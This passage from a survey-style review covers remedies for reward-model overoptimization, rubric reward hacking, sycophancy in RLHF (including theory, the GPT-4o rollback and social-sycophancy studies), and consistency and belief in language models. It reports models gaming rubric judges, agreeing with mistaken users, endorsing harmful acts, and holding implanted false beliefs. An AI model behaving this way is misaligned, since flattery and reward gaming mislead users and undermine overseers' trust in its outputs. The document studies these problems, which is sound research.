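Later work makes it less likely that the curves depend on one family of models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and small reward models from different families. They also added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels, and the gains still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. But they did not test human preferences, so the numbers in these curves are a poor guide to when to stop training a real product.

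### What the remedies have achieved

**Ensembles** combine the scores of several reward models. Averaging five models cuts the typical size of their independent errors by more than half, but leaves any error that all five share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced overoptimization without eliminating it, because their members often made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that a large enough ensemble removes unbiased, independent errors but not shared ones.

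**Fresh feedback** lets the reward model learn from the new kinds of answers the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds h·d·ln k to the final gold score, if g and h stay the same in every round. With the earlier values for reinforcement learning, a second round adds 1.24, a third another 0.73 and a fourth another 0.52.

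Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased over the rounds but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the base model each round was also safer, because a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover.

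Changes to the reward or the training procedure can also help. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the predicted probability that an answer beats a reference answer. This probability can't exceed 1, so one huge error can't dominate training. The pessimistic reward model mentioned earlier is designed to give low scores to unfamiliar answers, and policies trained on it did not need a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes large gradients. This method's advantage over a KL penalty was greatest with weak reward models.

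*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy on the best answers matters more than its average accuracy, because strong optimization mostly selects among high-scoring answers. It proposes rubrics as a remedy. An AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward reflects how many the answer meets.

Rubrics can be overoptimized too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong judge. Three more capable AI models checked the judges' decisions. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

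The strong judge did not solve the problem because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to penalizing errors or unwanted content. The three checkers preferred the trained medical model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The reversal in preference is too large to dismiss, although the verdicts all come from AI models and the researchers trained only one model per setting.

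Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to give the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the checkers' scores, while the weak judge's scores didn't show when to stop. Other researchers try to make the rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training so that the policy can't rely on any one of them, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins.

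## Sycophancy

**Sycophancy** means endorsing a user's stated or implied view because the user holds it, even when it is wrong. Raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and strong optimization can turn that preference into a habit in the model.

### When is agreement sycophantic?

Sycophancy depends on why a model gives an answer, so researchers test for it by keeping the question and the evidence the same and changing only what the user seems to believe. If the answer changes to match that belief, the model is sycophantic.

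Sycophancy changes the content of a model's answer, whereas politeness changes only the phrasing. If a cook believes that undercooked chicken looks fine, a polite model gently corrects the cook and a sycophantic one agrees. Sycophancy also differs from ignorance, which produces the same error for every user. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer to anyone, but a sycophantic model names Canberra when asked neutrally and accepts Sydney when a user suggests it.

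Sycophancy is hard to distinguish from giving way to a good argument. Pointing out a dropped minus sign gives the model a reason to change its answer, while only asking "Are you sure?" gives it almost none. But a user's belief can itself be evidence. A pharmacist's opinion about a drug should count for something, so a model that never changes its answer is also making a mistake.

A model's agreement with a correct user doesn't show whether the model is sycophantic. If a user says that 17 is prime and the model agrees, it might also have agreed that 21 is prime, in which case it was right by luck. Most tests therefore use mistaken users, but they need some correct ones too, because otherwise a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.

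No view is wrong on a question of taste. If a user likes orange curtains and wants help choosing fabric, the model should help her choose orange fabric. But if she asks how good her poem is, the model shouldn't rate it higher because she wrote it. Although the poem has no correct grade, a sycophantic model grades it differently for different users, so sycophancy is partly a failure of consistency.

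### Evidence from 2023

Early tests mostly used artificial prompts in which users announced their views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried more realistic requests on five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2:

| What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Said they liked, disliked or had written a text before asking for feedback | Gave warmer feedback on texts the user liked or had written, and colder feedback on texts the user disliked |
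| Challenged a correct answer without giving a reason | Often apologized or switched to a wrong answer; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2 |
| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, though they could name the real poet when asked |

The researchers then looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 human comparisons from one of Anthropic's datasets. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these labels predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

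Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was preferred, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the bias in the data was small.

To test a reward model directly, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also usually preferred the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These figures are close to the worst case because the researchers had picked each sycophantic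 answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection, with up to 32 candidates, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a misattribution. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated misattributions.

### When optimization increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization raises or lowers sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false view. Let A = 1 if an answer endorses that view and A = 0 if it corrects the user. A policy's sycophancy is its average value of A on these prompts.

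They write β for the inverse of the KL weight. With β as the KL weight itself, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/β), then divides by Z(x), which is the average multiplier under the base model. The average of A after training is therefore the base model's average of A·e^(r/β), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the original average of A gives their first theorem:

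$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive when answers that agree with the user tend to get larger multipliers. Let p be the share of the base model's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers for agreeing and correcting answers. The share that agree after training is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

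so sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the base model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The ratio of the multipliers is e^(0.5/β):

| β | m₁ / m₀ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 42% |
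| 1 | 1.65 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99% |

When β is large, e^(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the theorem reduces to a simpler rule:

$$\text{change in agreement}\;\approx\;\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\times\big(\text{mean reward of agreeing answers}-\text{mean reward of corrections}\big)$$

At β = 5 this gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 5, or 2.4 percentage points, which matches the table. So under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward (the **mean-gap condition**).

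The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the base model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification. Their conclusion holds only when optimization is weak. With the same reward gap, a base model's 1% agreement rate rises to 2.7% at β = 0.5, but to 60% at β = 0.1.

Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of the change, because the multipliers then depend mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers have a much higher average reward (1 against 0.15), and at β = 1 agreement rises from 40% to 48%. At β = 0.5, where optimization is stronger, most answers are corrections that score 3, and agreement falls to 19%. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could make agreement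 rise under strong optimization even if corrections had the higher average reward.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, with each answer weighted by its rank among the base model's answers instead of by e^(r/β).

### How raters' bias creates the gap

Only some comparisons can tell a reward model whether agreement is better than correction, namely those that pit an agreeing answer y₁ against a correcting answer y₀. Shapira and colleagues summarize the raters' bias on these mixed pairs by the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

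$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right]$$

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, the difference in reward within each pair equals the log-odds of the raters' preference. The mean reward gap then equals B(x), so a positive bias on a prompt satisfies the mean-gap condition. If the choices don't fit the model, the result still holds as long as the bias is large compared with the model's error.

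The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not determine the sign of B(x). Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters pick agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction. The few lopsided losses lower the average more than the many narrow wins raise it.

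This bias favors whichever view the user expresses. Raters could reward agreement with both supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage, so a dataset with equal numbers of each would still teach a model to agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may find an answer that agrees with the user kinder even when they don't share the user's view, or they may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that matches it. The researchers conjecture that if the second reason matters much, ratings will be most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this. Hired raters often judge answers to other people's prompts, but the thumbs buttons in a chatbot collect ratings from the users themselves.

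### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues next ask for the smallest change to RLHF that keeps sycophancy from rising. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model, they find the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a mistaken user:

$$r_{\text{new}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

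In the 40% example, the penalty λ is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 40%. In the example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.5, where training already reduces agreement. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a version that uses one λ for all prompts in which the user is mistaken.

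The penalty has two serious limits. It holds sycophancy at the base model's level, so if the base model agrees with mistaken users 40% of the time, the trained model does too. It also requires developers to detect during training when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. If the detector is imperfect, the policy can learn to exploit its errors, for example by endorsing a mistaken claim through selective framing.

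The researchers tested the theory but did not test the penalty. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief or an unsupported challenge, and instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as predicted.

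Models wrote these answers on instruction, so answers a base model would give without such instructions may score differently. But the split could explain the mixed results of 2023. A reward model can favor correction on most prompts and agreement on a large minority, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

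The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It said user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

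OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback," a line the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

User ratings affected the launch decision as well as the training. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the positive results. It has since called this the wrong decision. A test that asks users what they like has the same bias as a reward trained on what they like, so it was very unlikely to catch the problem.

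The episode fits the conjecture that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own prompts. It isn't a clean test, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate results for each.

### Flattering advice and its effects

Most tests of sycophancy use factual claims, but people also ask chatbots whether they behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied **social sycophancy**, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you," the reply both contradicts and flatters the user.

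The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice, with replies from Reddit users and professional columnists for comparison. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of them on average.

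The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans," is a difference in percentage points, though it reads like a ratio. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had posted a preprint under the same title with the underlying counts for the advice requests. People affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models 87% on average, a difference of 48 points, so the models affirmed users more than twice as often. No ratio can be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human figure is zero by construction. The 49 is close to the average of the three differences (48, 51 and 47 points).

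These rates count only answers that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected the user's action. That leaves out 69% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. If every answer counts, the preprint's figures look rather different:

| Answers to advice requests | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly affirmed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly rejected it | 19% | 3% |
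| Neither | 69% | 72% |

The models' lower rate of saying that someone is wrong accounts for more of the gap than their higher rate of praise. Two of the 11 models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, gave users clear affirmation about as often as people did.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where online judges had put them in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All ratings used a seven-point scale:

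| Supportive compared with critical replies | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgments. Participants also rated the supportive replies higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to come back to it.

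These experiments don't show how much a flattering chatbot shifts people from their starting point. The preprint's critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, whatever the user had done, so the effects reflect the difference between two biased chatbots. In the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to back down. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as support.

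The finding about quality ratings matters most for training. If people rate flattering advice higher, a reward model trained on their ratings will too, and the raters will not see the advice as flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

### How much does preference training cause?

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute. They also point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

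In theory, too, preference training can multiply an existing tendency but can't create a new one. In the 40% example, most of the sycophancy comes from the base model at β = 0.5 and from the reward at β = 0.1.

The GPT-4o update is good evidence that the choice of rewards matters a great deal in practice, because a change in post-training made an already popular model noticeably worse. It is also evidence that training can restrain sycophancy, since OpenAI says its main reward signal had been doing so. Cheng's study supports this too. The models it tested endorsed harmful or dishonest acts at rates ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, so a chatbot need not have a high rate.

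Preference training therefore probably determines whether an existing sycophantic tendency grows or shrinks. Nobody has cleanly measured how much each stage of training contributes. Shapira and colleagues describe most of the evidence as observational, and their own experiments start from models that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

### Remedies and current models

The simplest remedy is to prompt the reward model to favor truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N selection with the reward model prompted this way consistently produced less sycophantic answers than selection without the added exchange.

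The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers from it for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's original reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. Adding a request for truthfulness closed only part of this gap.

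Other remedies act on the reward or the model itself. Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by reading an agreement signal from a reward model's internal activity and subtracting it from the score. Deleting such a signal seems harder, since Fein's team found sycophancy too entangled with everything else in the reward models they tested. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind had some success fine-tuning models on synthetic examples that teach them to disagree with users' mistaken claims. Training a model to be consistent does not always help, and some versions have increased sycophancy.

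Changing who rates the answers would address the cause more directly. If the conjecture about self-rating is right, developers should give less weight to users' ratings of their own conversations and more to ratings by independent people who can check the facts. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioral problems block a release even when users like the model.

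Developers report progress since then. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions. Both companies have since replaced these models, and the newest OpenAI model in Cheng's comparison was GPT-5, so the rates in that comparison are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The reductions developers report are relative, so they don't show how often chatbots are still sycophantic. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, a difference that matters when hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for advice.

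## What it means for a model to be globally consistent

A chatbot might tell a café owner that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs and tell a union organizer that it doesn't. Each answer can look reasonable by itself, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two. A model is **globally consistent** if its answers and actions agree across prompts, topics and settings, wherever they bear on one another.

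The word covers several properties, and a model can have the weaker ones without the stronger. Here are six, roughly in order of how much they require:

| Kind of consistency | How a chatbot could fail |
|---|---|
| Same answer to a reworded question | It says yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and no to "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" |
| Same answer whoever asks | It gives the café owner a higher estimate of job losses than the organizer |
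| No contradictions among factual claims | It says that Charlie Chaplin died in 1977 and, in another answer, that he died during the Second World War |
| Acceptance of what its claims imply | It says that Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977 but can't say whether he reached 80 |
| Values that fit together across topics | It treats personal freedom as decisive against a tax on sugary drinks and as irrelevant to a tax on alcohol, and can name no difference that would justify this |
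| Conduct that matches self-description | It says it never flatters users, then rates a poem higher because the user wrote it |

We can tell whether two dates conflict by logic alone, but the tax example requires judgment, because alcohol may differ from sugar in some way that matters. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that this kind of coherence is essential to trust, because an agent could make a reasonable choice every time and still be unpredictable if its choices don't fit together. Coherence isn't enough, though, since a model could apply abhorrent values consistently.

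### Consistency as a score

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose one formula for many kinds of consistency. It needs a relation R between two prompts, such as "these ask the same question," and a relation S that should then hold between the answers, such as "these mean the same thing." The consistency function φ combines them:

$$\phi(x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2)=\mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big]-1$$

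The term in brackets is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The statement is false only when the prompts are related but the answers are not related as they should be, so φ is −1 for an inconsistency and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for larger groups of prompts, and a model's overall score is the average of φ over the answers it gives.

Suppose a model answers yes to one wording of a question 90% of the time and to another 60% of the time. Its answers match in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, so φ averages −0.42. A second model answers yes 60% of the time to both wordings. Rewording doesn't affect how often it answers yes, but its answers match only 52% of the time, so its φ is worse, at −0.48. Scoring single answers therefore mixes up sensitivity to wording with randomness. Comparing the probabilities of each answer under the two wordings would separate them.

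The first two kinds of consistency are forms of **invariance**: a given change to the prompt should not affect the answer. If f is the model and g is the change, then f(g(x)) = f(x). To describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance, Pres and colleagues let the relation R hold between two prompts that contain the same question but reveal different user preferences.

Under **equivariance**, a change g to the prompt x should produce a matching change g′ in the model's answer f(x), so f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). If a user asks for a distance in kilometers instead of miles, the number should be 1.609 times as large.

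Pres and colleagues also treat factual consistency as equivariance. Their rule is that if two statements contradict each other, the model should give them opposite verdicts. They imagine teaching a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, after which it should reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. This works if the model accepts the first statement, but the rule is too strict in general because two incompatible statements can both be false. Both are false here, since Meiji was modern Japan's first emperor and his era came after feudalism. A well-informed model would reject both and score −1.

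The last kind of consistency is between a model's **descriptions of itself and its behavior**. Here φ checks a statement such as "I would refuse this request but not that one" against what the model does in a set of cases. A mismatch doesn't show whether to correct the description or the behavior. A chatbot that admits to flattering users, and does flatter them, passes the test.

### Coherence and completeness

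Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, define two properties of the statements to which a model gives high probability:

- **Coherence:** if the model gives high probability to P and to Q, then P and Q are logically compatible.
- **Completeness:** if the model gives high probability to P, and P implies Q, then it also gives high probability to Q.

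A model with both properties is closed under deduction. The definition of coherence avoids the problem in the Meiji example because it forbids accepting two incompatible statements but allows rejecting both.

Completeness is the harder property to achieve. A model that can't give Chaplin's age at death may answer correctly once the prompt includes the years he was born and died. It can do the subtraction, but training on a text makes the text's statements more probable, not necessarily their consequences.

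Both definitions need care when a model holds many claims at once. Any two of the claims "Ana is taller than Ben," "Ben is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ana" can be true together, but all three can't, so checking pairs would miss the contradiction. Uncertainty also accumulates. If a model is 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. The model would be wrong to conclude that it has made no errors, even though that follows from the claims it accepts.

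A better standard for an uncertain model is that its probabilities should be consistent with each other. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask only for approximate consistency, since people aren't perfectly consistent either. They also point out that consistency can be tested without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one.

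### Consistently wrong, and too consistent

A perfectly accurate model would have consistent factual beliefs, because truths can't contradict each other, but a consistent model can still be wrong about many things. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 40,000 machine-written documents describing a world in which a false statement was true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it tasks where the statement mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. The trained models mostly gave answers that fitted the planted statements, except when those were blatantly false. A model that uses 450°F both when asked and in the code is more consistent than one that answers 350°F but writes 450°F into the code, though it is less accurate.

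Consistency also differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated. So is one who says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, provided it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. A model that answered like the first forecaster under one wording of the question and like the second under another would be calibrated under both, but would give conflicting forecasts for the same day.

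A model can give repeatable answers without being globally consistent. Developers can make a model's output nearly repeatable by always choosing the most probable next token, but its answers to different wordings of a question can still conflict.

The opposite danger is rigidity. A model that replies "It depends" to every question never contradicts itself, so φ gives it a perfect score on any test of invariance. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider it an open question when consistency helps and when it makes a model harmfully inflexible. Many answers should change with context. For example, the right dose of a drug depends on the patient's weight, so R should not pair a question about a child's dose with the same question about an adult's.

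Most of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding which differences matter. Pres and colleagues reply that it is usually easier to tell whether two answers conflict than to write a good answer. This is convincing for questions about capitals and dates, but much less so for questions about taxes on sugar and alcohol.

### When answers should change

A model role-playing a medieval physician can blame disease on bad air without contradicting what it says about disease elsewhere, because nobody takes the physician's lines as the model's own claims. But it can be hard to tell when a model is role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models readily interpret a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, so a researcher who invents a scenario to learn what a model thinks may get role-play instead. Fiction also doesn't excuse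 every inconsistency. If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb but lets a character in a story explain it in working detail, its conduct is inconsistent, because the instructions work equally well in either form.

If a user asks a model for one essay supporting a higher minimum wage and another opposing it, the essays should reach opposite conclusions. But the model should put the same effort into both, and they should agree on what a particular study found. A model that argues forcefully for one side and weakly for the other is inconsistent, even though no search for contradictions would reveal it.

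Pres and colleagues allow a model's answers to vary with a profile of values that the user has supplied or agreed to, but not with one inferred from traits such as race. Users with the same profile should get answers that agree on substance. Where two groups' principles call for different behavior, the answer for each group should satisfy that group's principles and violate the other group's. This last requirement seems too strong. Lentil stew is a good dinner suggestion for both a vegetarian and someone who avoids only pork, yet a literal reading of the rule would reject it. As with other kinds of personalization, the model can adapt its advice to a user's declared values but should give everyone the same facts.

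**Changing one's mind.** Suppose a model is 80% confident in a claim, and a user presents evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false. The odds in favor fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so confidence should fall to 57%. Staying at 80% would ignore the evidence, and dropping to 10% would probably mean giving in to the user. The same evidence should move the model equally far whether or not the user welcomes the conclusion, so a fair test compares conversations of both kinds. A model can also hold firm when it is wrong. When Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against the planted falsehoods for four turns, the trained models usually held firm and often tried to persuade the other model.

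A model that is uncertain about a moral question can respond differently to different users and still be consistent. If it is 60% confident that eating meat is wrong, it can help one user cook a steak and encourage another to give up meat, because neither reply implies certainty. But it would be inconsistent to call the question wide open in an ethics discussion and treat the answer as obvious when planning a school menu. Moral inconsistency is much harder to prove than factual inconsistency because it requires comparing degrees of confidence, which models seldom state, and because almost any pair of recommendations fits some mixture of moral views.

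### Whose views are they?

Anyone can check whether two answers conflict without deciding whether the model believes either of them. But calling the conflict a self-contradiction assumes that both answers express the views of a single entity.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) rejects this assumption and describes a language model as a simulator that can produce endless characters, none of which is its true voice. Its best example is the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has picked one only generates answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits those answers. On this view, a conflict between two conversations is like a disagreement between two characters.

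Consistency tests are still useful. Shanahan and colleagues suggest they can distinguish three sources of false statements. A model that is making something up will give very different answers when the user regenerates the reply. One playing an honest character with outdated information will repeat the same error. One playing a dishonest car dealer will lie to one buyer about the car's age and to another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows.

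The twenty-questions example shows less than it seems to, because we should expect no commitment to an arbitrary choice that was never written down. By contrast, a chatbot asked for the capital of France will say Paris however often the user regenerates the reply. The researchers note that a model could record its object in hidden notes. They were also writing about raw pretrained models, and they say it is unclear how well their account applies after fine-tuning. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, a 2024 paper, keeps the role-play framing but accepts that it becomes more legitimate to speak of belief as conversational agents gain abilities.

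Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would justify such talk. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for finding the truth, and people track the truth anyway in some areas. Because models can't collect on bets and their behavior is limited, the two philosophers propose looking inside, using small programs called probes that read a model's internal activity. An internal signal counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

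| Standard | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal marks settled claims correctly | Other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this," give the same results |
| Coherence | Its verdicts respect logic and survive rewording | Those other properties can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | One signal works across all subjects | Some evidence suggests that the signal differs even between affirmative and negative statements about cities |
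| Use | The model relies on the signal to produce its output | Nobody fully understands how models turn such signals into text |

One probe that seemed successful has already failed these standards. It identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France," its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

The standards may be too strict. On one rival theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, regardless of one's internal workings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs. Agents that carry out long tasks also produce much more behavior to examine than the chatbots of 2024 did, which weakens the case for relying on probes.

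Other philosophers worry that storing useful information is not enough for belief. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the AI researcher Peter Hase gives Filan the example of a wolf's tracks in snow. The snow carries information about the wolf but has no beliefs about it, because beliefs must also aim at truth. Filan asks why this matters if treating a state as a belief helps predict what a model will do. Hase answers that such predictions are less reliable when a system's desires distort its beliefs.

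If having beliefs requires some coherence, as the coherence standard holds, then a model that contradicted itself everywhere would have no beliefs at all, rather than inconsistent ones.

A third account attributes a model's views to a character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, but argue that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which has fairly stable beliefs and values. This explains why training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, since someone who slips in such flaws is more likely to have that wish. The effect goes away if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The researchers compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

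The Assistant can still be inconsistent. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to portray a coherent character and failing. That is plausible, but if every contradiction can be explained as a failed attempt at coherence, no contradiction can count against the theory. Ajayi and colleagues offer a version that is easier to test, which is that a real character should have stable values across situations and over time.

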